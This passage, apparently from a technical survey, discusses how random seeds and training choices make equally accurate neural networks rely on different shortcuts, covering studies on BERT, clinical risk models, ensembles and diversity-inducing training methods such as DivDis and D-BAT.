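A predictor that doesn't associate the profession with either gender should have a difference $\Delta$ of about zero. The team calculated $\Delta$ for many professions and correlated it with the percentage of women in each, according to US labour statistics. The 100 predictors had nearly the same accuracy on the task itself, but this correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

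In the other task, the predictor had to identify which of two people a pronoun referred to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation with the labour statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work on different kinds of model found a range of 0.31 to 0.55, so changing the seed made about as much difference as changing the model. More accurate predictors were only slightly more likely to have strong gender associations, which suggests the associations are not needed for accuracy.

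These are some of the clearest examples of models trained from different seeds relying on a shortcut to different degrees. Yet all 100 predictors had correlations well above zero on both tasks, so the seed changed the strength of the stereotype but not its direction.

The pretraining seed also mattered. D'Amour and colleagues compared the variance between checkpoints with the variance among predictors from the same checkpoint, using F statistics of 9.66 for sentence similarity and 7.91 for pronouns. With 20 predictors per checkpoint, an F of 9.66 implies that the choice of checkpoint accounts for a share

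$$\frac{(F-1)/20}{1 + (F-1)/20} \approx 30\%$$

of the variance in gender correlation, and an F of 7.91 implies about 26%. An ensemble fine-tuned from one public checkpoint would miss that part of the variation completely. Five checkpoints are too few for a precise estimate, though, and the team gives p-values here only to convey scale, since the data probably break the assumptions of the test.

The five checkpoints also differed without any fine-tuning. Their overall scores on StereoSet, a benchmark of social stereotypes, spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, which differed in size, architecture and training data. Results also varied on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, including HANS, and a predictor's result on one such test was usually a poor guide to its result on another.

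The team trained 20 copies of word2vec, an older kind of language model that represents each word as a list of numbers, and measured how closely each copy linked groups of people with particular ideas. All 20 had strong gender associations, but on three tests of racial associations, the strength varied so much that statistical significance often depended on the seed.

### Predicting kidney injury from health records

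The last system predicts acute kidney injury in hospital patients up to 48 hours ahead. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions on records from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, using five seeds for each of three types of recurrent unit, the component that carries information from one time step to the next. Privacy measures had altered some values, so the dataset was suitable only for research on methods.

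The shortcut here is hospital routine. Staff usually measure creatinine, the blood marker used to diagnose kidney injury, in a routine morning test. A measurement at another time often means a doctor is already worried. In the test data, kidney injury followed 5.4% of creatinine samples taken between 6am and noon but 9.2% of those taken between 6pm and midnight, although injuries were about equally common at all hours.

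The stress test moved each patient's records to a different time of day. A stronger test also removed every blood test outside a basic panel. The team scored the versions by the area under the precision-recall curve, adjusted for how rare the injury is, where higher is better. For predictions between midnight and 6am, the two changes together lowered every version's score by between 1.1 and 2.5 points, so all 15 had learned to use the routine to some extent.

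The scores by recurrent unit show how much an experiment can miss if it varies only the seed. The SRU and UGRNN versions did equally well on the ordinary test data, scoring 34.4 to 35.0 and 34.5 to 34.9 between midnight and 6am. After both changes, all five UGRNN versions beat all five SRU versions over the whole day, scoring 34.1 to 34.8 against 33.5 to 34.0. Retraining only the SRU model would have shown a spread of half a point, but not that an equally accurate design relied less on the routine.

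Versions with the same unit could still react differently to individual patients. The team compared two versions that used the third unit, LSTM, and differed only in their seeds. When the team moved early-morning records to the evening and removed the extra blood tests, one version withdrew 1,700 alarms and the other 1,663, but only 646 of these were the same. That overlap is small enough to matter for patients, but far larger than the roughly eight alarms expected if each version's withdrawals had been spread at random over the 333,000 early-morning measurements. This comparison exaggerates how closely the versions agree, because only existing alarms can be withdrawn.

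In a preliminary experiment, the team trained a model without the time of day as an input, and it was as accurate as the others. This suggests that a model doesn't need the timestamp, but this one may still have used the time of day. The team could recover it from the model's internal signals with 85% accuracy, so the model could evidently infer it from other parts of the record.

### Why seed variation is a one-sided test

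If two equally accurate runs behave differently under stress, and measurement noise doesn't explain the difference, the pipeline is underspecified in that respect. Runs that behave the same don't rule out underspecification, because retraining may reach only a small part of $\mathcal{F}^*$.

For example, every run of the retraining protocol on Shah and colleagues' slab data would have relied on the linear coordinate. An engineer could have mistaken this for a structural failure and wrongly blamed the data.

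Uniform results count for less when the pipeline has a strong preference. Suppose each of $M$ runs picks the shortcut with probability $q$ and otherwise picks the intended feature. A structural failure makes all the runs alike with certainty, so seeing $M$ identical runs multiplies the odds in favour of a structural failure by

$$\frac{1}{q^{M} + (1-q)^{M}}.$$

For ten runs, this factor is 512 if the pipeline is equally likely to produce a predictor that uses the shortcut or one that doesn't, but only 1.1 if 99% of its predictors use the shortcut. Uniform failure is therefore strong evidence of a structural cause only if we already know that the pipeline would otherwise have produced both kinds of predictor.

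D'Amour and colleagues first illustrate the same problem with an epidemic model that involves no neural network. Its two unknowns are the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average length of an infection $D_{\text{inf}}$, but case numbers from early in an epidemic determine only the growth rate $\beta - 1/D_{\text{inf}}$. If cases grow at a rate of 0.2 per day, infections could last one day, with about 1.5% of the population infected at the peak, or 20 days, with about 48% infected. When the team fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting guess for $D_{\text{inf}}$, and drawing the guesses from a different distribution changed the spread of forecasts. A modeller who always started near five days would get nearly the same forecast every time, even though very different epidemics would fit the data equally well.

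Their genetic example shows variation that retraining from new seeds could hardly have revealed. The task was to predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants, many of which are so closely correlated that any one of a cluster can stand in for the rest. The team built 1,000 linear models, each with a different choice of representatives from 129 clusters. All performed similarly on British participants, but they varied far more on a "non-British" group, and a model's rank in one group barely predicted its rank in the other (a correlation of 0.135). For a given choice of variants and penalty, a linear model of this kind has only one solution, so retraining it from a new seed would have changed almost nothing.

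Models retrained from new seeds can also score alike because the stress test probes the wrong property. In a theoretical model with random features, D'Amour and colleagues show that two networks with the same error on unshifted data can compute almost unrelated functions. A small shift designed against one network can triple its error while barely changing the other's. A test with an unrelated shift would not have distinguished them.

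For these reasons the team calls retraining a "conservative indicator" and says the study underestimates underspecification. They conjecture that varying the optimizer, batch size, learning rate and similar choices would uncover a much larger set of equally good predictors. The results for the recurrent units give some support to this conjecture.

Variation between seeds also doesn't explain the part of a failure that all the copies share. The 50 ResNets were equally accurate on ordinary images and differed by several points on pixelated ones, but that variation doesn't show whether any network with the same training data and ordinary accuracy could have scored 60%. The 56-point fall might be unavoidable, or it might reflect a bias common to all the copies. BiT did much better, but it had more training data and higher ordinary accuracy, so its result fits either explanation. The direct test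 is to look for a network that does better with the same data and ordinary accuracy. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, ran this kind of search on other datasets by forcing models to differ, and found predictive features that ordinary training had ignored.

### Follow-up studies in medicine

Later work has mostly come from medicine, where a change of seed can alter a patient's treatment. In *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) used the records of about 1.6 million Stanford patients to predict emergency hospital admissions. They trained each model ten times and simulated a clinic that can contact only its highest-risk patients each month. The ten versions' lists of patients overlapped less when the clinic could contact fewer people.

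They also compared full rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings match. Two neural networks put about $(1-\tau)/2$ of all pairs of patients in opposite orders. For emergency admissions in general, $\tau$ was 0.93, so the networks disagreed on the order of about 3% of pairs. For admissions related to diabetes, which were extremely rare in the data, $\tau$ was 0.59 and they disagreed on about 21%. These differences appeared on ordinary test data, without any distribution shift.

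Lopez-Martinez and colleagues recommend ensembles as a remedy, and averaging several networks raised $\tau$ for emergency admissions to 0.98. Averaging makes the list less arbitrary for patients, but it doesn't remove errors that all the networks share, and it makes those errors look more reliable.

*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) retrained models 100 times on simulated data and on records of deaths within 30 days of a heart attack. Its "decision flip rate" is the pairwise disagreement $D$ about whether a patient's estimate crosses a treatment threshold. Neural networks and logistic regression often had similar overall scores, but the networks' estimates for individual patients were much less stable. Changing only the seed could move those estimates about as much as drawing a new training set.

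Miller and Blume conclude that the stability of individual predictions should be a main criterion for choosing between models of comparable accuracy. Patients benefit from consistent decisions, but a stable model can still be arbitrary. Suppose two predictors always have the same value in the training data. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights gives them equal weight on every run, so the flip rate is zero, even though using either predictor alone would fit the data equally well. Choosing the pipeline whose seeds agree most may therefore select the one with the strongest built-in preference.

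Seed variation also affects claims that one system is better than another. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, collected published figures for medical imaging and found standard deviations between seeds of 0.002 to 0.024 on scales from 0 to 1. They added this variance to the usual standard error for comparing segmentation methods A and B:

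$$SE^2 = SE_{AB}^2 + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2.$$

A larger test set shrinks $SE_{AB}$ but not the seed terms $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$. If both are 0.01, there is about a 24% chance that a one-point lead reverses the true order, even with unlimited test images. The published figures come from small datasets, and Sanchez and colleagues expect less overall variation on larger ones.

Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to the retinal one and reported absolute scores as well as deviations. In *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, they trained a network from four seeds to grade diabetic retinopathy on a public dataset, then tested it on images from another source. They measured agreement with expert grades by a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The four versions scored between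 0.87 and 0.89 on the original dataset, but their mean score fell to 0.41 on the new images, with a standard deviation of 0.057.

The versions therefore varied much more on the new images, but all four failed. Given that mean and standard deviation, none can have scored above 0.50. The main version's sensitivity to disease serious enough for referral fell from 92.7% to 35.0%. Boumeshed and colleagues found that resetting the decision thresholds with labels from the new source recovered only part of the loss. The two datasets also used different grading protocols, so the cause may not be a shortcut.

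The effect of the seed can depend on the output measured. *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit*, a study of brain-tumour segmentation on African scans, found that changing one component's seed shifted the tumour-core results by as much as the difference between the two systems compared. For the whole tumour, the seed's effect was far smaller than that difference.

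Stable results can also be poor. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) reports fine-tuning four pretrained chest X-ray models from three additional seeds. X-WIN and RadJEPA barely changed, with a standard deviation of at most 0.001, but their average AUCs were only 0.633 and 0.616, where 0.5 is chance. CheXWorld scored 0.616 with the original seed but averaged 0.579 with the new ones. CheXWorld and RadJEPA would have looked equally good on the original seed alone.

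## When different seeds do learn different features

Some of the best evidence that a seed can change what a network learns comes from language models. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the standard BERT model 100 times on MNLI, a large dataset for this task. They started each run from the same checkpoint and changed only the initial weights of the new last layer and the order of the training examples.

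All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI examples, and pairs of copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. But they behaved very differently from one another on a stress test.

### How far the copies followed word overlap

The stress test, HANS, contains sentence pairs on which particular shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". A network that always follows the shortcut scores 0% on pairs like this, and one that guesses scores 50%. The table gives the accuracy of the 100 copies on such pairs.

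| Type of pair | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive sentence | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All five types | 5% | 28% | 55% |

The same copies can differ widely on one construction and make the same errors on another. On the swapped sentences, the best and worst copies must have disagreed on at least 66% of the pairs. On the passive sentences, every copy was wrong at least 96% of the time, so any two gave the same wrong answer on at least 92% of the pairs.

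The best copy's 55% is only slightly better than chance, but guessing can't explain it, because every copy scored at least 93% on pairs where word overlap gives the right answer. The best copy must have used some information about word order. HANS also tests two shortcuts based on phrases and clauses. On pairs where those shortcuts mislead, no copy averaged more than 14% for one or 24% for the other. As with the gender associations in BERT, the seed mostly changed how strongly a copy followed a shortcut that all of them used to some extent.

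Averaging would not have fixed the swapped sentences. A majority vote can be right about a pair only if at least half the copies are right about it. With a mean accuracy of 19%, that can happen on at most 38% of the pairs. Disagreement among the copies could still have warned a user that something was wrong.

Runs can also differ because some of them trained badly. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a small paraphrase dataset. After allowing for the limited size of the test set, the estimated standard deviation in error was 0.21 points for the standard model and 2.08 points for the large one. Some variation between copies of the large model may therefore come from failed training. Failed training doesn't fit the HANS results, since all 100 copies did equally well on MNLI.

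McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that BERT is equally likely to reach, so small random differences determine which one it reaches. They also cite earlier work on artificial tasks in which the type of network mattered. In one study, researchers trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on data that fitted two rules. For some types, the copies consistently learned the same rule. For others, some copies strongly favored one rule and some strongly favored the other.

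### Two basins and two shortcuts

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, took the same 100 copies of BERT and measured the MNLI loss along the straight line between each pair. They used a stricter version of the loss barrier $B$, which they call the convexity gap. It is the largest barrier on any part of the line:

$$\mathrm{CG}(\theta_1,\theta_2) = \max_{0\le\beta,\gamma\le 1} B\big(\gamma\theta_1+(1-\gamma)\theta_2,\;\beta\theta_1+(1-\beta)\theta_2\big).$$

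Grouping the copies by this gap produced clusters of 88 and 12. The larger cluster averaged 30.1% on the word-overlap pairs and the smaller one 9.6%, although their MNLI accuracies were similar, at 84.4% and 83.9%. Copies in the larger cluster still used a shortcut. They tended to treat a sentence as implying every complete clause inside it, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply that the artist slept. Copies in the smaller cluster treated a sentence more like an unordered bag of words and made this mistake less often.

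These barriers are easier to interpret than the ones between networks trained from scratch. When Juneja and colleagues tried to match the hidden units of different copies, the best match they found left the units in their original order, presumably because the copies started from the same checkpoint. Differences in unit order therefore probably don't explain the barriers.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes splitting the copies by HANS score and splitting them by connectivity as essentially equivalent. The published averages imply a looser link. The difference between the clusters accounts for a variance of

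$$0.12 \times 0.88 \times (0.301 - 0.096)^2 \approx 0.0044$$

in the word-overlap scores, out of a total of about 0.0152. That is 29%, so most of the variation was between copies in the same basin.

The results on other tasks were weaker. Copies trained to spot duplicate questions also formed clusters, but the clusters' average scores on a test with reordered words were close (0.436 and 0.424 on a scale from 0 to 1). Of 48 copies trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, only one was separated from the rest by large barriers. It also had the best score on sentences from unfamiliar sources, which would happen by chance one time in 48.

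Changes to training could remove the split. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining and a slightly different training objective. Its fine-tuned copies did better on the word-overlap pairs and formed no clear clusters, although the barriers between them were about as large as those between copies of BERT. Juneja and colleagues also tried training BERT's new last layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network, which greatly reduced the barriers and removed most of the clustering. They point out that copies trained this way are more alike, so combining them in an ensemble has less benefit.

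### Several features of similar strength

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, explain why networks trained from different seeds might learn different features from the same data. A photograph of a car usually shows headlights, wheels and windows, and any one of these is enough to recognise it. They call data like this "multi-view".

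Their simplest setup has two classes with two features each. Both features of the correct class appear at full strength in 80% of examples, only the first does in another 10%, and only the second does in the remaining 10%. Each example also contains one of the other class's features at low strength.

A network quickly learns one feature per class, and the seed determines which. With those features it can classify 90% of the training examples, which then contribute almost no gradient. The other 10% are too few for it to learn the second feature, so it memorises them by their noise. It reaches 100% accuracy on the training data and 90% on new data. The same gradient starvation makes every seed learn an easier cue, but here neither feature has a consistent early advantage.

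If each network learns one of a class's two features at random, all five members of an ensemble will miss a particular feature only about 3% of the time. The average of their outputs can be right even if few members learned the feature in an image, because the others give only weak outputs on that image.

The full theorem covers $k$ classes with two features each, where only one feature is strong in a fraction $\mu$ of examples. With high probability, a single network has a test error between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$, while the ensemble's error is at most $0.001\mu$. The number of networks needed grows only as a power of $\log k$.

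The proof assumes that the number of classes, $k$, is very large, the features point in perpendicular directions, and each feature occupies a few patches of the input. The network is a two-layer convolutional network with a smoothed version of ReLU, trained by gradient descent on the whole dataset. The main version of the proof also assumes only about $k^{0.2}$ single-feature training examples per class, which is about four when there are 1,000 classes.

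The two features don't have to be exactly equal. Allen-Zhu and Li allow one to be consistently stronger by a constant factor, and the seed can still change which one the network learns first. The activation function helps to explain this. For small inputs, the smoothed ReLU rises with the fourth power of its input. If a feature of strength $s$ occupies one patch, a unit's weight $\alpha$ on that feature therefore grows early in training roughly as

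$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \propto s^4\alpha^3,$$

and it takes off after a time proportional to $1/(s^4\alpha(0)^2)$. A feature half as strong as its rival wins if its starting weight is more than four times as large. In the two-weight example, the same difference in strength required a starting weight 13 times as large, so the network affects how much is left to the seed.

Experiments on photographs fit the theory. Ten copies of a 34-layer ResNet averaged 71.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100, and combining their predictions raised this to 76.9%. Training the sum of ten such networks as one model gave only 68.9%. A single network trained to reproduce the ensemble's probabilities reached 73.7%, so a network of that size can learn more than it does in ordinary training. On artificial data drawn from Gaussian distributions, copies varied more in accuracy, but averaging their predictions did not help. Random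 differences between runs are evidently not enough for averaging to help, and the data must also contain several usable features.

In the theory, every feature that appears at full strength points to the correct class, so none of them is a shortcut. An image that lacks one of the features is like the grey square rather than the red one. If two equally strong features implied different labels, averaging the networks' predictions wouldn't show which label was right.

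### Joining the features from separate runs

Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, looked for differences inside the networks rather than in their predictions. Let $\Phi$ be the set of features that a network passes to its last layer, and $C_P^*(\Phi)$ the lowest loss that a linear classifier can reach with them on data from distribution $P$. One run's features $\Phi_1$ add information to another's if

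$$C_P^*(\Phi_1 \cup \Phi_2) < C_P^*(\Phi_2).$$

Combining the features from two runs may help very little on the training distribution but a good deal on another one. To test this, Zhang and Bottou trained copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet from different seeds and joined the features from their last hidden layers. They then trained a new linear classifier on the joined features for other photo collections, including iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photos.

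| Source of the features | Weights | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% |
| One network four times as wide | 375 million | 78.5% | 38.7% | 74.8% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained jointly | 94 million | 75.6% | 41.9% | 74.1% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained separately | 94 million | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% |
| Ten ResNet-50s trained separately | 235 million | 78.4% | 49.7% | 79.6% |

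The wide network was slightly better than the separate runs on ImageNet but much worse on the new tasks. Part of the separate runs' advantage on those tasks comes from giving the new classifier more features. But the four jointly trained networks gave it just as many and produced less than half of the improvement on iNaturalist.

Abe and colleagues found that an ensemble and a wider network perform almost equally well, even on shifted photographs. The two results are compatible because they kept the networks' original last layers, whereas this experiment trained a new last layer with labels from the new task. Networks from separate runs can contain different features and still make similar predictions, in which case disagreement among them would not reveal the difference.

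Zhang and Bottou think a single training run tends to lose features that don't improve performance on the training task. They compared networks trained with and without weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights during training. Removing it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.9% to 91.4%, but raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 29.2% to 49.7% when they reused the CIFAR-10 features there. When they reused CIFAR-100 features for CIFAR-10, removing weight decay raised accuracy by only three points.

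Yunis repeated the main comparison in 2026 with ten small networks and one network four times as wide, which had roughly 16 times as many weights as each small one. A linear classifier for a new task reached an accuracy of 0.298 on the ten small networks' joined features and 0.251 on the wide network's features. This comparison is less tightly controlled because the ten joined layers supply more features than the wide network's layer.

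The same thesis shows that this variety can be limited. When Yunis trained a network in the ordinary way on the joined pictures of digits and vehicles, it too relied completely on the digit. The separate runs on photographs found more features than one run did, but that doesn't mean any of them learned a cue much harder than the rest.

### A shortcut of adjustable difficulty

In a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) tested ensembles on conflicting cues. Each image showed the black silhouette of a handwritten digit on a photograph. Every digit had its own set of $N$ photographs, so a network could classify the training images by memorising the backgrounds, though this became harder as $N$ grew. The main test used the same photographs but reassigned them among the digits.

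With eight backgrounds per digit, LeNet, a small convolutional network, scored 71.3% on this test, and an ensemble of eight LeNets scored 88.4%, a gain of 17 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 27). With four backgrounds per digit, the ensemble only raised accuracy from 37.5% to 42.1%. With 32 or more, single networks already scored above 91%, so there was little left to gain.

Hidayat also measured how often the prediction matched the digit paired with the background in training. With eight backgrounds, this fell from 26.9% for one network to 16.3% for the ensemble. The ensemble's accuracy and this 16.3% add up to more than 100%, so at least 4.7% of the test images must still have had a background that matched their digit after the reassignment. Even a network that read every digit correctly would appear to follow the background on those images.

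These results could mean that some networks learned digits and others backgrounds, or that each network used both cues and made its mistakes on different images. Hidayat measured reliance on the background only after averaging, and acknowledges that this can't separate the two explanations. The choice of ensemble members mattered most when the number of backgrounds was intermediate, so the members probably did differ in their use of the background.

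The gain from ensembling also depended on the loss function. The networks above used squared error. With cross-entropy and eight backgrounds per digit, a single network scored about 38% and an ensemble of eight networks scored about 37%. The largest gain with cross-entropy was 5.3 points, with 16 backgrounds per digit.

A larger single network can also do better than a small ensemble. With 16 backgrounds, one residual network with 369,000 weights beat a pair of smaller ones with 349,000 weights in total by 25 points (confidence interval 7 to 43). But the thesis excluded runs that had not learned the training task well, which were 6 of 20 for the smaller design and 1 of 10 for the larger. Larger networks did not always do better, either. With eight backgrounds, the larger residual network scored only 26.6%, far below LeNet, which has about 62,000 weights.

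These results all come from one artificial dataset in which the background matched the digit in every training image. They are good evidence that ensembling can reduce errors from a shortcut, but we can't reliably infer from them how often it will.

### What separates these cases from convergence

Different seeds seem most likely to learn different features when no cue has a decisive advantage. The table separates the conditions researchers have varied from the explanations that remain inferences.

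| Condition | What researchers varied | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Relative ease of the cues | Shah and colleagues compared equal and unequal cues, and Hidayat made the background harder to memorise | BERT finds word overlap and word order about equally easy |
| Strength of the correlation | Wimmer and colleagues changed how often the shortcut appeared, but tested only images without it | Counterexamples make seeds differ on conflicting cues |
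| Training length | Juneja and colleagues followed the clusters through fine-tuning | Seeds switch to a harder cue at different times |
| Dataset size | Fellaji and Pennerath measured disagreement but not cues | More examples that need the second feature make every seed learn it |

The evidence is strongest for relative ease. The background experiment agrees with Shah and colleagues' slab data, since the largest gains came where neither cue dominated. However, the number of training images stayed the same, so adding backgrounds also made each one appear less often. Nobody in these studies measured how hard each cue was for BERT to learn.

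The strength of the correlation between the shortcut and the label should matter because counterexamples keep producing gradient during training. MNLI's training data probably contains some counterexamples. Its held-out set includes pairs that share most of their words but in which the first sentence doesn't imply the second, and all 100 copies of BERT misclassified some of them. Similar pairs in the training data may have taught some copies more about word order than others. One could test this by varying the share of such pairs and fine-tuning many copies at each level.

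Longer training did not make the copies converge in the duplicate-question task. Some copies near the edge of the smaller cluster moved towards the larger one, but those near the centre of either cluster became more firmly part of it. These results cover only a few passes through the data. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simplified model, a network with enough counterexamples eventually learns the harder feature. If the time this takes varies with the seed, stopping midway would produce an ensemble in which only some members have learned it, and longer training would make them agree again.

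The effect of dataset size has the least direct evidence. In the multi-view theory, a network never learns the second feature because too few examples require it. More of those examples might teach every network both features, which would reduce disagreement because each network had learned more. Adding examples that contain both features would not have that effect, since a network can already classify them with the one it has learned.

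How easily a network learns a cue depends on both the data and the training pipeline, including the loss, as in the background experiment.

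## Training members to differ, and what this shows seeds had missed

If the loss function affects which cues networks learn, researchers can change it to look for predictors that ordinary seeds don't produce. They train several networks on the same labelled data and add a penalty for being alike. If one of these networks fits the data about as well as an ordinary one but follows a different cue, it belongs to the near-optimal set, and the data allow a wider range of predictors than the ordinary seeds' agreement suggested.

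The new network has to be accurate as well as different. If it makes many more mistakes on ordinary held-out data, there is good reason to leave it out of the ensemble. On artificial data, researchers usually know in advance that an accurate alternative exists, because they can remove the easy cue and train on the other. Experiments on such data therefore test whether a search can find the neglected cue without anyone specifying it. On natural data nobody has a full list of cues, so finding a network that is both accurate and different would be new evidence that training from different random seeds had missed something.

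### Penalising similar input gradients

A network's input gradient records how much its output would change with a small change in each part of the input. Teney and colleagues use it as a guide to what the network relies on. For two classifiers $g_i$ and $g_j$ and a training example $h$, they measure similarity by the dot product

$$\delta_{ij}(h) = \nabla g_i^{\star}(h)\cdot\nabla g_j^{\star}(h),$$

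where $g^{\star}$ is the score of the label that the classifier ranks highest. They start the classifiers from different random weights and train them together to minimise

$$\sum_i \mathcal{R}(g_i) + \lambda\sum_{i\neq j}\sum_k \delta_{ij}(h^k),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the ordinary training loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The loss pins down every classifier's output at the training examples. The penalty makes the outputs change in different ways as the input moves away from those examples.

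In the linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, trained on inputs $y(1, 1)$, the input gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$. Two networks that use only the first cue both have the gradient $(1, 0)$, so the dot product of their gradients is 1. If one of them switches to the second cue, the dot product falls to 0 and the training loss stays the same.

The main test used the four-block pictures on which 32 ordinary networks had all relied on the handwritten digit. The table gives the highest accuracy any network in each collection reached when only one block still predicted the label, averaged over five repeats. The last row is for the same kind of network trained on pictures in which only that block was predictive.

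| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary seeds | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 32 networks with the penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 networks with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| One predictive block | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Picking the best network using test labels makes any collection look better, but even with this advantage, the ordinary seeds did no better than chance on three of the blocks. The penalised networks mostly specialised in one block each.

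The last row limits what these results can show about ambiguity. A network of this design that used only the photograph would be right about 69% of the time on ordinary held-out pictures, while one that used the digit would almost never be wrong. The photograph rule therefore falls outside any near-optimal set with a small tolerance, and even the house-number rule is ten points less accurate than the digit rule. The ordinary seeds missed informative cues, but in this experiment those cues did not support equally accurate predictors.

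On natural images the gains were small. In one task, Teney and colleagues trained 64 small classifiers on features from a frozen pretrained network to recognise activities such as climbing. The training photographs showed climbers on rock, and the test photographs showed them on ice. The best ordinary classifier scored 64.9%, and the ensemble of all 64 scored 63.1%. The penalty raised these scores to 67.1% and 66.1%. But spectral decoupling, which penalises confident outputs without comparing networks, reached 67.0% and 65.2%. Most of the improvement may therefore have little to do with finding different cues.

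When the team trained networks on photographs, cartoons and sketches and tested them on paintings, the penalty raised the best network's accuracy from 85.7% to 86.8%. The ensemble's accuracy stayed at 84.6% because the penalty produced worse networks as well as better ones. The network that did best on paintings also did better on a separate collection of photographs, where AUC rose from 0.746 to 0.797, so its advantage was probably not just luck on one test set.

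The method is sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. Lee and colleagues reimplemented it and got similar results on the original four-block pictures. But when they doubled the pictures' height and width, none of 16 penalised networks scored above 52% on any block except the digit. The method also failed this way on the original pictures when the networks shared their earlier layers.

### Disagreement on unlabelled images

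A more direct approach is to train networks to disagree on images that separate the cues. These images need no labels, but they must include combinations missing from the training data, such as red squares.

Lee and colleagues do this with DivDis, which gives one network several output layers, or heads, that share everything before them. Each head learns the labelled data in the usual way. On the unlabelled images, the method penalises the mutual information between the predictions $\hat{y}_i$ and $\hat{y}_j$ of each pair of heads:

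$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MI}}(f_i, f_j) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j)\,\|\,p(\hat{y}_i)\,p(\hat{y}_j)\big).$$

This is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. Another term stops a head from giving every unlabelled image the same label.

DivDis penalises mutual information between the heads' predictions. Rewarding opposite answers would be simpler, but a head could then follow the same cue as another head and reverse its answer. When two labels are equally common, heads that always disagree have a mutual information of 0.69 nats, the same as heads that always agree, so the penalty discourages both.

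To choose a head, the team then ranks the unlabelled images by how much the heads' predictions differ, gets labels for the top few, and keeps the head that classifies the most of these correctly.

A version of Waterbirds with every mismatched background removed from the training set gives the most useful comparison with ordinary seeds. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8% on its hardest group of test images. (Another table gives 7.0% for a single ordinary network's hardest group, so the baseline is uncertain, but it is low either way.) Applying DivDis's selection step to that ensemble raised the score only to 36.0%, so neither member can have been good at ignoring the background. DivDis with two heads reached 82.4% on its hardest group and averaged 87.6% over all groups. The labels used for selection therefore don't explain the gain. DivDis used unlabelled images to push its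 heads to learn a second rule, and nothing in the ordinary ensemble's training did this.

Ordinary networks can also agree while using every available feature. On a synthetic task with three input coordinates, Lee and colleagues found that independently trained networks all used a roughly equal mix of the three. DivDis heads diverged, each relying more heavily on one coordinate. Training ordinary networks independently had therefore not revealed the single-coordinate rules.

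Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train whole networks one after another, a method they call D-BAT. The first network trains normally. The second fits the same labelled data but pays a penalty on each unlabelled image $\tilde{x}$ for agreeing with the first. With two labels, 0 and 1, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{A}(\tilde{x}) = -\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big),$$

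where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two networks' probabilities for that image. If both give label 1 a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second network instead gives label 0 a probability of 0.9, the penalty drops to 0.20.

They prove that this leads the second network to the other cue in a simple case much like the red circles and green squares. In training, colour and shape both match the label perfectly, and the first network follows colour exactly. The unlabelled data contain only red squares and green circles, which are absent from training. The second network can disagree with the first about these only by giving the answer that shape implies, so its best solution is to follow shape and ignore colour. The proof depends on having these mismatched combinations.

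The experiments show the same effect. In every training image, the digit's colour matched its class. When the test images were coloured at random, an ordinary network scored 12.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, while the better of two D-BAT networks scored 90.2%. Two networks with those scores must give different labels to at least 77.9% of the test images.

The table compares single networks on three other datasets. In the last column, the unlabelled images came from a different source than the test images.

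| Labelled data | Ordinary network | D-BAT, unlabelled images like the test set | D-BAT, other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit joined to clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit joined to vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
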